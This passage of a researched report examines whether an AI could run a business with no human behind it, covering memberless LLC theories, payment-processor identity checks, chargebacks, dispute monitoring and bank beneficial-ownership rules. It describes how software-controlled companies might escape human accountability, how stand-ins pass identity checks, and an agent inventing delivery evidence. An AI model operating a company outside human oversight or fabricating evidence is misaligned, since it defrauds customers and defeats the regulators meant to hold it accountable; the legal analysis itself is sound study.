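The fourth step depends on the wording of the statutes. Bayern relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law from the same commission that wrote the model act on electronic contracts. In a piece for the University of Oxford (2019), he counted more than twenty states whose LLC laws follow it. Under this act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule isn't among them. The official comment confirms that, apart from dissolution by a court or by the state, the grounds for dissolving a company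 are default rules, which apply only if the members have not agreed otherwise. On this reading, the founder can override the 90-day rule in the operating agreement before leaving, and the company continues indefinitely.

Only one state would need to allow LLCs with no members, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company formed to questions about its internal management. An LLC that was valid in that state could then do business in others.

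This plan still requires a human founder, who signs the certificate and then leaves the company with no one in it. The company needs a registered agent and, in Delaware, a natural person to receive the agent's messages, though it could pay for both. Bayern concedes that the software would have to be able to hire a lawyer when someone sued the company, and he suggests putting one on retainer from the start. The federal tax number is a harder problem because its responsible party has left.

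### Would a court allow it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argued against the plan in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). By Bayern's account, Scherer first claims that a company that loses its last member would stop being an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute lets an LLC survive for a time with no members. Scherer also reads the statute's use of "him or her" for managers as a sign that the legislature had humans in mind. This argument is weak because companies have managed New York LLCs for decades.

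Bayern also shows that LLCs without members are familiar. Virginia's statute lets an LLC form without any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The 2006 version of the model act let formation firms keep "shelf" companies ready for future customers.

These examples help Bayern less than he suggests, because most of them still require someone to become a member. The model act voided a shelf company's filing unless the organizer reported a member within 90 days. In New York and Delaware, an operating agreement can lengthen the period for replacing the last member, but the company avoids dissolution only if someone becomes a member. Delaware also defines an LLC as having one or more members. Another difficulty applies even in states that follow the model act, which defines the operating agreement as an agreement of the members. If all the members have left, a court may ask whose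 agreement the software is carrying out. Bayern's reading of the 90-day rule itself is sound, but a judge who disliked the result would have reasonable grounds for rejecting it.

The remaining objection is that a company run by software with no owner is absurd, and courts avoid absurd readings of statutes. Bayern replies with a hypothetical in which a robot's LLC buys a house for 350,000 dollars. Eight months later, when the house is worth 390,000, the neighbors find out who lives there and sue. Bayern argues that returning the house to the seller, who was paid in full, would be a windfall, and that the neighbors have lost nothing. By the time anyone notices such a company, it may have made millions of small transactions with people who were content with them. This is a good argument against undoing old deals, but a weaker one against winding the company up from that day on, which a state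 could ask a court to do. Bayern accepts that the state could still regulate or dissolve the company, but notes that dissolution only begins the winding-up, which can take years, and that the company can own property and go to court throughout.

If the fourth step fails, Bayern offers substitutes in which the company technically still has members. Two LLCs can become each other's only members once the founder leaves both. Corporate law stops companies from voting their own shares through such circular ownership, but LLC statutes usually have no equivalent rule. Alternatively, the company can have members who are unable to act in practice. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, under an agreement that no decision is valid unless 990 of them approve it. Four people who like the project and promise not to interfere would probably work as well. In the Oxford piece, he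 asks whether a company with no members really differs from one whose single member has promised by contract to leave the software alone.

That last version seems the most realistic, and it changes who is exposed, because a member who has limited her own powers is still a person whom a bank or tax office can name. An LLC protects her from the company's debts, but Bayern notes that it doesn't protect anyone from liability for their own wrongs, which could include releasing a dangerous program.

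Delaware also limits how far an LLC agreement can restrict its members. In May 2026 the state's Court of Chancery, which hears most Delaware company cases, decided *In re Dynamk Fund Advisors*, a dispute over a deadlocked LLC. According to National Law Review's *Deadlock and Dissolution of LLCs Addressed by Delaware Court of Chancery* (2026), the judge wrote that LLCs are not purely contractual, because the state that charters them keeps the final say over dissolution. He also warned that contractual limits on dissolution can lead to untenable results. The case didn't involve AI, and the ruling doesn't bind other states, but it suggests that a Delaware judge would feel able to act despite an agreement drafted to keep everyone out.

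Secrecy may protect such a company better than any statute. An operating agreement is private, so a challenger would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said that even regulators who wanted to prevent these structures would find it very hard, because there are so many jurisdictions and methods. The shell-company experiment supports this claim.

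### Threat or target

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading of the law and was appalled by it. He argued that companies with no human controller would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest. A program that runs a fraud, for example, can't be sent to prison. A company would also give the program an identity it could use to trade and build up wealth while customers assumed they were dealing with people. He wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on keeping algorithms from controlling companies.

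LoPucki traces the danger to four features of company law. Algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. Companies can move to another jurisdiction quickly. Governments, especially American ones, don't know who controls the companies they charter. States compete for company fees, so none has much reason to be strict.

The third feature is well supported, at least up to the early 2020s. A state that didn't know whether a company's owner was a drug dealer was unlikely to know whether the owner was a program. The first feature looks overstated. In the UK, Germany, Singapore, Hong Kong and Estonia, a company needs a human director, whom the law holds responsible even if she follows all of a program's suggestions. An algorithm could control such a company in practice through a stand-in, but this would not be lawful control without a human. LoPucki and Bayern had no memberless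 company to study, so they couldn't check the claim that criminals would come first. A criminal in 2018 who wanted a company with no visible human could get one more easily by hiring a nominee.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, who works on AI and law, took almost the opposite view of the same possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (*Science*, 2023). In a popular version for Technical.ly, they repeated that some states allow an LLC with no human owner. They expected that nonhuman entities not directed by humans might enter the legal system like a new species, and they preferred to let them in under conditions, because injured people can sue a company run by an AI and regulators can inspect it, which they can't do with an AI operating on the internet outside any company. They also proposed building legal rules into AI agents and training other AI systems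 to check compliance.

Suing a company is useful only if it has assets to lose. An LLC can start with no money, and a program running one could move its earnings elsewhere before a court issued a judgment. In 2014, Bayern proposed terms that would partly address this. A state could let an autonomous company exist as long as it paid a yearly fee, gave courts a digital address for legal papers and satisfied any judgments against it. Requiring the company to hold insurance or a minimum sum of money would do more, but American LLCs don't normally have to do either.

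Reyes (2021) reported that several states were considering changes to their business statutes to accommodate autonomous businesses. Since July 2021, a Wyoming law has let groups register as LLCs if they make decisions through programs on a blockchain. The law was meant for groups with human members who vote, so it doesn't settle whether a company can do without them. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* proposes letting an AI manage private firms that are not corporations and keeping corporations for human managers, arguing that corporations can do more damage.

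## Card payments and chargebacks

A company can exist for years without outsiders knowing who runs it, but it will have trouble accepting cards while its operators stay anonymous. A customer's bank can reverse a card payment months after the sale, so the firms that would have to cover the reversal want to know who the merchant is. They ask many of their questions because of this risk, and would probably still ask them if no law required it.

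### Who bears the loss

In the early 1970s, an American who paid by card for a sofa that never arrived usually still owed the bank, because card agreements treated the debt as separate from any dispute with the shop. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which took effect in October 1975, changed this. Under the act, a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed counts as a billing error. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the bank. The bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Also in 1974, the UK made card lenders jointly liable with the seller for many purchases. A 1978 US act gave debit card users narrower protection, mainly against errors and unauthorized payments.

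These acts place the loss on the cardholder's bank. Card network rules, chiefly those of Visa and Mastercard, let the bank pass the loss on through a chargeback, in which it reverses the card payment after a dispute.

Suppose a hiker pays 48 dollars for a set of maps on Dana's website. His bank approves the payment and sends the money, less a fee, through the card network to the acquirer, the bank that admits merchants to the card networks. The acquirer passes it to Stripe, the processor, which credits Dana's Stripe account and later transfers the money to her bank. If the hiker disputes the charge, the 48 dollars goes from Dana back to his bank by the same route.

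Each firm in the chain can recover the money only if the next one still has it. If Dana's LLC has emptied its bank account and closed, Stripe bears the loss. If Stripe couldn't pay either, the acquirer would bear it. In the UK and the European Economic Area, a Stripe company can act as the acquirer (Stripe, 2026).

The sums can be large even for a small shop. If Dana takes 2,000 advance orders for a 60-dollar atlas she will print in four months, her customers have paid 120,000 dollars before the book exists. If the printer goes bankrupt with her deposit, all 2,000 customers can ask their banks for refunds, and the LLC shields Dana's savings. The acquirer has in effect lent money to a company it may know little about.

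### What Stripe asks about the people

Stripe requires a short application about the business, what it sells and the applicant's connection to it. After completing it, a business can take live payments immediately, according to Stripe's *Activate your account*, and Stripe can make further checks while the business trades. In the 1990s, a small merchant commonly waited days or weeks for an acquirer to decide on its application.

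The applicant has to be a human. Stripe's general terms as of July 2026 let only people aged 13 or over open an account, and anyone under 18 needs an adult's backing (Stripe, 2026). Dana can still have an AI agent fill in the form. ConductAtlas' *Stripe Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the terms of 28 September 2026, reports a new clause under which any action an AI agent starts binds the user. If the summary is right, Stripe's contract now has the same rule of attribution that US law applies to electronic agents.

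Stripe then needs details of the company, its representative and its owners. Private companies must identify their owners but public companies need not, according to Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts*, which covers businesses that reach Stripe through another platform. Stripe treats a company as private if it doesn't specify. According to its *Required verification information*, Stripe may also ask for a person's nationality, job title, passport, political exposure (whether the person holds or is close to public office) and "proof of liveness", which shows that a live person is in front of the camera.

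Stripe asks most applicants for much less at first. The representative of a US company gives the last four digits of her Social Security number or other individual tax number. According to Stripe's *Business Rep/Owner Tax ID requirements for US Companies*, every listed owner must do the same once the account has taken 500,000 dollars in total, and must give all nine digits if Stripe cannot find them from the information it already has. A representative with no US number can give a foreign tax number, with documents showing that she is not a US taxpayer. The 500,000-dollar threshold makes no difference to Dana, who is both representative and sole owner, but a company with several owners can trade for a long time before the others supply their numbers.

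If software can confirm the typed details, Stripe may ask for nothing more. Otherwise, it may ask for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, which Stripe's *Uploading photo of government-issued ID FAQ* describes as necessary only "in some cases". Someone who lives outside the account's country must use a passport, according to Stripe's *Acceptable verification documents*. Software also makes most of these decisions. Stripe's check usually takes a few seconds, and a human reviewer looks at a small number of cases, according to *What to expect during identity verification*, a help page from 365Agents, whose AI agents make calls and send texts for businesses.

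In some countries, Stripe also checks a company's owners against the national business register, and its *Company beneficial ownership and director requirement* warns that a mismatch may affect payments. The page lists the United States among these countries, but a Delaware certificate doesn't name an LLC's owners, so there may be little to compare. The check is more useful in the UK, where the public register names directors. *UK Stripe Verification*, a guide from the fundraising platform Zeffy, tells charities that directors need no further verification if Stripe can match them to public records. European requirements changed again in 2026, when Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* announced new checks on owners and directors to align with the UK and Irish financial regulators.

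Processors also screen every new name against government sanctions lists, because US law forbids dealings with the people and companies on them. Software finds possible matches, and staff normally decide whether the applicant is the person listed or merely shares a name.

These checks establish that a person with the given details exists and, if there is a selfie, that she was probably at the camera when the account opened. They provide little evidence of who runs the business, so a stand-in who uses her own name and face can pass. Checkout.com, another processor, addresses control more directly. It requires an authorized signatory, whom *Required verification information for US businesses* describes as the key decision-maker for the business. A founder who leaves every decision to AI agents would have to consider whether she fits that description. An AI with no human to name could not honestly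 complete either application.

### Underwriting and reserves

Acquirers also assess the risk that a merchant won't be able to pay, which an identity check doesn't measure. In this assessment, called underwriting, they consider what the business sells, how long customers wait for it, how many customers are likely to complain and how much money the company could raise if they did. Checkout.com asks for the expected yearly volume, the largest likely payment and the average price. Stripe may ask for annual revenue and the number of workers, which may be zero for a business run by AI agents.

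Card networks set the minimum checks that an acquirer must make before signing a merchant. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires the acquirer to collect and verify information about the merchant and each principal owner, screen for sanctions and search a list of terminated merchants. The acquirer may keep records such as credit reports, bank statements and a site inspection report with photographs of the premises and the inspector's signature. For an online shop, the acquirer must also review the website and keep monitoring it. If an acquirer neglects the screening and doesn't correct this within 30 days, Mastercard can charge it up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, to a maximum of $500,000 in 12 months.

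An acquirer or processor that has doubts about a merchant can accept the merchant but delay payouts, so that it still holds the money from a sale when the first complaints arrive. It can also hold a reserve, which is some of the merchant's money set aside for future losses. If Stripe kept 10 percent of Dana's sales for six months and she sold 20,000 dollars' worth a month, it would be holding 12,000 dollars after half a year. From then on, it would release 2,000 dollars each month and keep another 2,000.

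Under its September 2026 terms, Stripe can fund a reserve from new sales, from money the merchant sends, or by debiting the merchant's bank account. Stripe alone controls the reserve and can change the reserve's terms when it thinks the risk has changed. It releases the money only once it is satisfied that the risk has passed. Stripe also takes a security interest, a claim that ranks ahead of ordinary creditors, over everything it owes the merchant. If the merchant's balance goes negative, Stripe can debit the merchant's bank account.

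Stripe may also demand a guarantee, which can make a human personally liable despite the LLC. If Dana signs a personal guarantee and her company can't cover its chargebacks, Stripe can pursue her savings. The terms also allow a guarantee from a parent company or a bank, or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. This makes underwriting the easiest card-processing requirement to meet with money instead of a person, since an AI-run company with enough cash could do without a human guarantor if Stripe accepted one of these alternatives.

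Dana must also promptly tell Stripe about any changes in the company's owners, representatives or activities, and about any official investigation of the business. Mastercard requires acquirers to repeat the opening checks when they confirm or suspect that a merchant has a new owner. If Dana disappeared and her software kept selling maps, it might be some time before anyone noticed. But if the balance sat untouched for long enough, Stripe might have to hand it to the government as abandoned property.

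The demands on a merchant come from different places, and staff and software share the decisions.

| Step | Source of the demand | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the company and its owners | Law on banks and payment firms, repeated in network rules | Mostly software; staff take unclear cases |
| Sanctions screening | Law, repeated in network rules | Software finds matches; staff normally clear them |
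| Searching the list of terminated merchants | Mastercard's rules | Software searches; the acquirer decides |
| Reserve, guarantee or payout delay | The processor's contract | The processor, usually with software that scores risk |
| Customer's right to dispute a charge | Law, widened by network rules | The cardholder's bank |
| Evidence, deadlines and arbitration | Network rules | The banks, then the network |

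### One disputed payment

The hiker paid Dana on 3 March for maps she promised to deliver by 10 March. On 20 April he tells his bank that they never came. Visa usually allows disputes like this for 120 days after the expected delivery, so he has until 8 July. The bank credits him with 48 dollars and files the dispute. Stripe takes the 48 dollars from Dana's balance, normally charges a fee and gives her a deadline to reply.

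| Stage | What happens | Usual limit under Visa's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Dana sends proof of delivery through Stripe, and the acquirer forwards it | 30 days for the acquirer; less for Dana |
| Pre-arbitration | The hiker's bank explains why it still disagrees | 30 days |
| Reply | The acquirer accepts the loss or refuses | 30 days |
| Arbitration | The hiker's bank asks Visa to rule, and the loser pays the fees | 10 days to file |

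If everyone used all their time, the request for arbitration would reach Visa 100 days after the dispute, on 29 July. Mastercard's stages are similar, but the acquirer has 45 days to respond. In Visa fraud disputes, the acquirer instead starts the pre-arbitration stage if it wants to contest the charge.

Few small disputes reach arbitration. It costs the losing bank several hundred dollars, so neither side has a good reason to pursue it over 48 dollars. Dana may not have the choice anyway, because the acquirer is the party to the arbitration. If she doesn't respond to the dispute at all, she loses the money.

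Dana's side of this procedure doesn't require a human. She has to provide the right evidence by the deadline, which for an undelivered parcel is mainly the order, the address and the carrier's tracking record. Stripe sells a service that assembles and submits such evidence automatically. Software is even better suited to Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0, a rule for some disputes in which a cardholder denies having made a payment. The merchant must show at least two earlier undisputed payments on the same card, made 120 to 365 days before the dispute, that match the disputed payment in details such as the customer's IP address or device. If the data match as required, the cardholder's bank bears the loss.

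A dispute about whether the maps were as good as Dana claimed on her website takes more judgment, but an AI can compare the description with the product and write a reply. If an agent invented a delivery record, it would commit fraud in the name of Dana's company, and she would have to explain it.

The people who have to act in a chargeback are mostly on the customer's side. The customer complains, and someone at his bank may read what he and Dana have sent. Banks automate the simple cases, though, so a chargeback can probably begin and end without anyone but the customer thinking about it.

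### Counting the disputes

A merchant can win many disputes and still lose its account, because card networks count how often customers complain. Visa uses the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which replaced separate fraud and dispute programs in 2025. Each month, Visa adds a merchant's fraud reports and disputes and divides the total by the merchant's settled payments (Visa, 2025). The calculation includes only Visa payments made without the physical card, which are practically all the Visa payments an online shop receives.

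Take a US shop with 120,000 such payments in a month, 1,200 fraud reports and 900 disputes:

(1,200 + 900) / 120,000 = 2,100 / 120,000 = 1.75%

Until the end of March 2026, Visa's limit for a US merchant was 2.2 percent, and this shop would have been under it. On 1 April, Visa lowered the limit to 1.5 percent. Visa now classes a US merchant as "excessive" if its ratio reaches that limit and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. This shop meets both conditions, with 2,100 reports and disputes. With the same sales, it would need 301 fewer, or 1,799, to fall below 1.5 percent.

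As written, the formula counts a payment twice if the cardholder's bank both reports it as fraud and disputes it. If all 900 disputes were over payments already among the 1,200 reported as fraud, the shop's ratio would still be 1.75 percent, even though only 1 percent of its payments had been reported or disputed.

Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* puts the fee at 8 dollars for each fraud report or dispute once a merchant breaches the limit more than once in 12 months. The first month over the limit is therefore a warning. If the shop stayed in the program with the same figures, the fees would come to 16,800 dollars a month. TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative* explains that Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fee on to the merchant.

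The acquirer has its own, lower limits. Visa classes an acquirer as "above standard" when the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.5 percent and as "excessive" at 0.7 percent. Suppose this shop's acquirer handles 6 million payments a month with 28,800 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 0.48 percent. The shop accounts for 2 percent of the payments but more than 7 percent of the fraud reports and disputes. Without it, the acquirer's ratio would fall to about 0.45 percent. The acquirer might reasonably drop the shop even if the shop paid every fee.

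Dana's business is too small for Visa's merchant limit. If she had 400 payments and ten disputes in a month, her dispute ratio would be 2.5 percent, but she would be far short of the 1,500 cases needed to reach it. She could still exceed her acquirer's own limits, which may be stricter than Visa's, according to *Visa VAMP’s Tighter Threshold Is Now Live* by Justt, a company that contests chargebacks for merchants.

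Software can handle most of the work of keeping the ratio down. Visa doesn't count disputes that the merchant resolves early enough through an approved pre-dispute service, so software can watch for warnings and refund the customer before a formal dispute begins. Justt, which has an interest in merchants fighting disputes, cautions that a refund isn't always the right choice. A merchant can also lower the ratio by describing its products honestly and using a name that customers recognize on their statements.

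### A ban that follows the person

An acquirer that drops a merchant for one of a set list of reasons must report the merchant to MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants), a database that other acquirers search. Mastercard now calls it MATCH Pro. The acquirer must add the entry within five calendar days of deciding to drop the merchant.

The grounds include:

- fraud reaching 8 percent of sales by value over the previous three months, with at least ten fraudulent payments and 5,000 dollars or more involved
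- Mastercard chargebacks above 1.5 percent of sales transactions, worth at least 5,000 dollars over three months
- transaction laundering, in which a merchant puts through sales that its agreement with the acquirer doesn't cover
- illegal sales, insolvency, identity theft, or breaches of card-data security and other network rules

Insolvency is on the list even though it may involve no dishonesty at all. Dana's bankrupt printer could put her there.

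An entry lasts five years and lists people as well as the company. The acquirer can record up to five principal owners, whom Mastercard defines as anyone who owns, controls or has rights to the merchant or its account. A later search can match an owner's name, Social Security number, driver's license, date of birth, phone number or email address. If Dana's first LLC ended up on the list, she could form another in an afternoon with a new name and tax number, but her own details would still bring up the old entry. The system also matches names that sound alike, such as Lee, Li and Leigh, so an acquirer must check that it has the right person.

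Company addresses can mislead in the same way, because thousands of unconnected companies may share a registered agent's address. Mastercard therefore requires the acquirer to include the suite or box number when a listed business uses one.

The list is formally only a warning, and an acquirer may accept a merchant on it, but many refuse to take on a risk that another firm has already rejected. Processors' contracts can also keep a person out. Stripe's forbids anyone to open an account for the benefit of a user it has suspended or terminated, unless Stripe agrees.

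Getting off the list early is difficult. Mastercard may remove an entry if the acquirer reports that it made a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor card-data security has since met the standard. In its privacy notice, Mastercard (2025) makes the acquirer responsible for accuracy and redirects listed people's requests to the acquirer where appropriate. The firm that dropped the merchant therefore usually decides whether the listing was correct. The acquirer must answer a removal request within 30 days and may not use the threat of a listing to collect minor debts. The Green Sheet describes an acquirer that listed a merchant for "fraud" during a public controversy. There had been no fraud, and the acquirer eventually withdrew the entry and admitted it had been worried about its reputation.

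Being put on the list would make card payments difficult for Dana for five years, which gives her a strong reason to watch what her agents sell. A stand-in risks the same penalty for a business she may know nothing about, and may discover it only when she wants to open a shop of her own. An AI without a human has no name or tax number to list. The database can hold its website, phone number and email address, but the AI could continue operating under another person's details if someone lent them.

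People have used stand-ins to pass these checks for years. In 2018, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Apex Capital Group and the two men behind it over "free trials" that turned into paid subscriptions. According to the agency, they had obtained merchant accounts through dozens of shell companies with straw owners. The acquirers had verified the identities of real people who didn't run the business. The defendants later settled. A Latvian firm that had processed payments for them also settled, agreeing to pay 3.5 million dollars.

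### Letting another firm be the seller

Dana can avoid needing a merchant account by selling through a merchant of record, a firm that sells to the customer in its own name. Firms such as Paddle and FastSpring do this for software makers. If Dana sold a desktop version of her hiking app this way, the firm's name would appear on the customer's card statement. The firm would collect the sales tax, handle disputes and pay Dana what was left after its fee. These services mostly handle digital products, so she would still need Stripe for the printed maps.

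The acquirer now deals with the merchant of record, checking that firm's owners, holding a reserve against its sales and counting disputes over Dana's app in its dispute ratio. An entry in MATCH for excessive chargebacks would normally name the merchant of record.

A merchant of record is the seller, and takes on the seller's duties to the customer and the tax office. Using one differs from borrowing a friend's merchant account, which the card networks treat as transaction laundering. Stripe also bars users from acting as a "pass-through agent" that adds no value for customers.

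The reseller still has to pay Dana, so it does its own checks. It asks for her identity details or her company's, the owners' names, a tax form and a bank account, and it screens her against sanctions lists. It also usually reviews the product and website before sales begin. If customers complain, it can deduct refunds from what it owes her, hold back her payouts or stop working with her. Dana therefore answers the reseller's questions instead of an acquirer's, and may find them less demanding because the reseller sees every sale and receives the money before she does.

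An AI that sells through a merchant of record still needs a human, because a merchant of record that follows the law can't send money to a payee it hasn't identified. The arrangement's weak point is that the acquirer must rely on the merchant of record to know its suppliers. In June 2025, Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle an FTC complaint that it had run sales for deceptive tech-support schemes through its own merchant accounts, which hid the schemes' operators from the banks. The settlement also requires Paddle to screen its clients and monitor them more closely.

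## Business bank accounts before and after Synapse

Whether Dana sells through Stripe or a merchant of record, her earnings have to end up in a bank account. Since 2003, US banks have had to identify any company that opens an account, but they have had to identify a human behind the company only since 2018.

### An account for a set of papers

Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 led to a rule requiring banks to identify their customers. The rule covers every account opened on or after 1 October 2003, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC's) *Bank Secrecy Act Examination Procedures for Customer Identification Programs*. The FDIC insures US bank deposits and supervises many of the banks that hold them.

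*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a current regulation in the government's online eCFR, requires a bank to collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth for individuals. The bank must then check enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It also compares the name with government lists of suspected terrorists.

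When a company opens an account, the customer is the company, and the bank can verify it with documents that show it exists, such as certified articles of incorporation or a business license. The rule requires the bank to look at the people with authority over the account only in cases the bank considers risky, when documents and databases have failed to establish who the customer is.

In 2010, a Delaware certificate, a business address and an EIN could have satisfied the federal rule for an LLC like Dana's without revealing its owner. Most banks probably asked for a driver's license anyway, since they wanted to know who could sign on the account, but that person could be an employee rather than the owner.

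The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes these rules, acknowledged in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) that banks did not have to know who owned or controlled their company customers, which let criminals and corrupt officials use the financial system anonymously. Customers of the firms that offered Findley and his colleagues untraceable companies in 2011 and 2012 could therefore lawfully have taken those companies to an American bank.

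### Owners of 25 percent and one person in charge

FinCEN's customer due diligence rule closed most of that gap on 11 May 2018. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets out the rule's two tests. The ownership test covers each individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly. The control test requires one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive or a managing member.

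| Company | Named under the ownership test | Named under the control test |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's LLC | Dana | Dana |
| Four friends with 25 percent each and a hired manager | All four friends | The manager |
| Five friends with 20 percent each, one of whom manages | Nobody | The friend who manages |
| A company wholly owned by a trust | The trustee | One individual who runs the company |
| A nonprofit corporation | The test does not apply | One individual who runs it |
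| An LLC with no members, run by software | Nobody | Nobody fits |

Sometimes no one meets the ownership test, but the control test always requires one person to be named. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, concludes that every company the rule covers has between one and five beneficial owners.

The bank's need for someone who runs the company is a serious obstacle to Bayern's LLC with no members. It also applies to his alternative with 1,000 paid strangers, even though each stranger owns only a tenth of one percent, too little to have to be on the form. The rule exempts listed companies, regulated financial firms and a few narrow kinds of credit, but not an ordinary checking account for a small online shop.

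The rule is much less effective at detecting a stand-in, someone named as an owner or controller who isn't really one. The bank collects each person's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verifies their identity, for which a photocopy of an identity document is acceptable. Whoever opens the account certifies, to the best of their knowledge, that the information is correct. The bank may then accept the company's word about who owns it, unless it knows something that casts doubt on the answer. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* notes that FinCEN distinguishes verifying a person's identity from establishing that the person owns or controls the company.

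A stand-in can therefore pass both this check and Stripe's, although the form would be false. The rule counts ownership through any "contract, arrangement, understanding" or relationship, so a nominee who holds half the company for someone else is not the owner the bank is looking for. An inattentive founder who remains the LLC's managing member probably still meets the control test, as well as the IRS's definition of a responsible party.

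Banks in the EU and the UK have had to look for a company's owners since about 2007, a decade before American banks. They look for anyone who owns more than 25 percent, a threshold that an EU regulation will change to 25 percent or more from July 2027. If no such owner exists or the bank can't find one, it identifies a senior manager instead, so an AI with no human to name would fail this check too. British banks can't rely on the public register alone to identify owners.

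### Who does what in banking-as-a-service

Many small businesses open an account in an app and never deal with a bank directly. The company behind the app, a fintech, arranges for a licensed bank to hold the money. This arrangement is called banking-as-a-service. Often a third firm connects many fintechs to several banks. Synapse, a Silicon Valley startup, was one of these firms.

| Job | Who normally does it |
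|---|---|
| Finding customers and running the app | The fintech |
| Holding the money | The partner bank, often in one pooled account |
| Recording how much belongs to each customer | The middle firm, or sometimes the fintech or the bank |
| Collecting identity details | The fintech or the middle firm, under the bank's procedures |
| Answering to the banking regulator | The bank |

A bank may rely on another financial institution's identity checks only if a federal regulator supervises that institution, the institution has its own duty to guard against money laundering, and it certifies its program to the bank every year. A typical fintech doesn't meet the first condition. The bank can still hire the fintech to collect passports and addresses, but the bank remains responsible for the checks.

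The pooled account is called an FBO ("for the benefit of") account. Suppose 10,000 customers of an app keep $40 million in one, and $8,000 of it belongs to Dana. The bank can see the total, but only the ledger shows Dana's share. Deposit insurance would help her if the bank failed, but it does not pay out when only the firm that keeps the ledger fails.

### The collapse of Synapse

Yotta, a savings app that offered prizes to depositors, was one of the fintechs that used Synapse. In October 2023, Yotta moved its customers' accounts to Synapse's brokerage arm despite having serious concerns about Synapse, according to California's financial regulator, the DFPI. Yotta had told 18,000 Californians that their deposits were safe and federally insured.

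Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Banking Dive reported that TabaPay, a payments company, agreed to buy its assets for $9.7 million but withdrew less than three weeks later, saying Synapse had not met the conditions. More than 100,000 people then lost access to their accounts while the firms disputed how much each customer was owed. Synapse dismissed its last employees on 24 May. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former chair of the FDIC, as trustee.

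On that day, the four partner banks held about $219 million of customers' money in pooled accounts. According to a July 2024 report by the trustee's law firm (Cravath, 2024), $110 million was at AMG National Trust, $62 million at Lineage Bank, $47 million at Evolve Bank & Trust and only $43,339 at American Bank.

The banks had the cash but couldn't tell whose it was. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* lists the reasons. Synapse had spread individual customers' money over several banks, and its records did not match the actual movements of funds. Before the bankruptcy, it had also made large transfers between banks without clearly assigning them to particular customers. If Synapse moved $10 million from one bank to another without recording whose money it was, neither bank could tell which of them now held a particular customer's $8,000.

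There was also a shortfall of money, which the trustee's estimates put at 65 million to 95 million dollars, according to Fintech Business Weekly. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated it at 60 million to 90 million. Finra, which regulates US brokers, found a gap of about 92 million dollars between Synapse's ledgers and the money at one bank, apparently Evolve.

Evolve Bank & Trust denied having any shortfall, saying in *An Open Letter to Our Open Banking Customers* that it had enough to pay out all the customer money it held. Its claim and Finra's could both be true, because Finra compared the cash with Synapse's ledger, which Evolve disputed. In October 2024 consultants finished reconstructing the balances at Evolve, which began paying customers the next month. Evolve complained in *Evolve Update on Synapse Reconciliation* that the other three banks had not agreed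 to share the data needed to work out who held what.

By January 2025, customers had received more than 192 million dollars, which Cravath (2025) gives as 87 percent of the 219 million reported to be at the banks. That percentage excludes the missing money. If the trustee's estimates of the shortfall are included, customers had received closer to two-thirds of what Synapse's ledger showed.

Some people also fared much worse than the average. In late 2024, 13,725 Yotta customers who had deposited $64.9 million were due to receive $11.8 million, or 18 percent, according to *Thousands lose savings in Synapse fintech collapse* (2024). One of the people locked out, a former schoolteacher in Texas, had saved more than $280,000 from the sale of her house and learned that she could recover $500.

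The bankruptcy estate ran short of money and work to match the records stopped, according to PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion*. The trustee preserved copies of the ledger and asked the court to dismiss the case or convert it to a liquidation, and the court dismissed it. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* reports that the CFPB then assigned 46 million dollars to the victims from a fund of penalties it had collected in other cases. That would cover between half and three-quarters of the CFPB's estimate of the shortfall. In May 2026, two years after the accounts froze, California fined Yotta a million dollars and ordered it to tell customers how to seek money from the CFPB fund.

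### Bad records and bad identity checks

The evidence suggests that Synapse was a bookkeeping failure, though people often cite it as a KYC failure. Evolve could have confirmed Dana's identity from a passport and a selfie, but not whether her $8,000 was at Evolve, at Lineage, or missing. The problem was in the pooled accounts. In July 2024, the trustee knew of no reported shortfall in the ordinary deposit accounts that some Synapse customers had, according to Cravath (2024).

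A fintech could also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a perfect ledger in which many of the account holders were stand-ins. Nobody would lose any savings, but the bank would not know whom it was serving.

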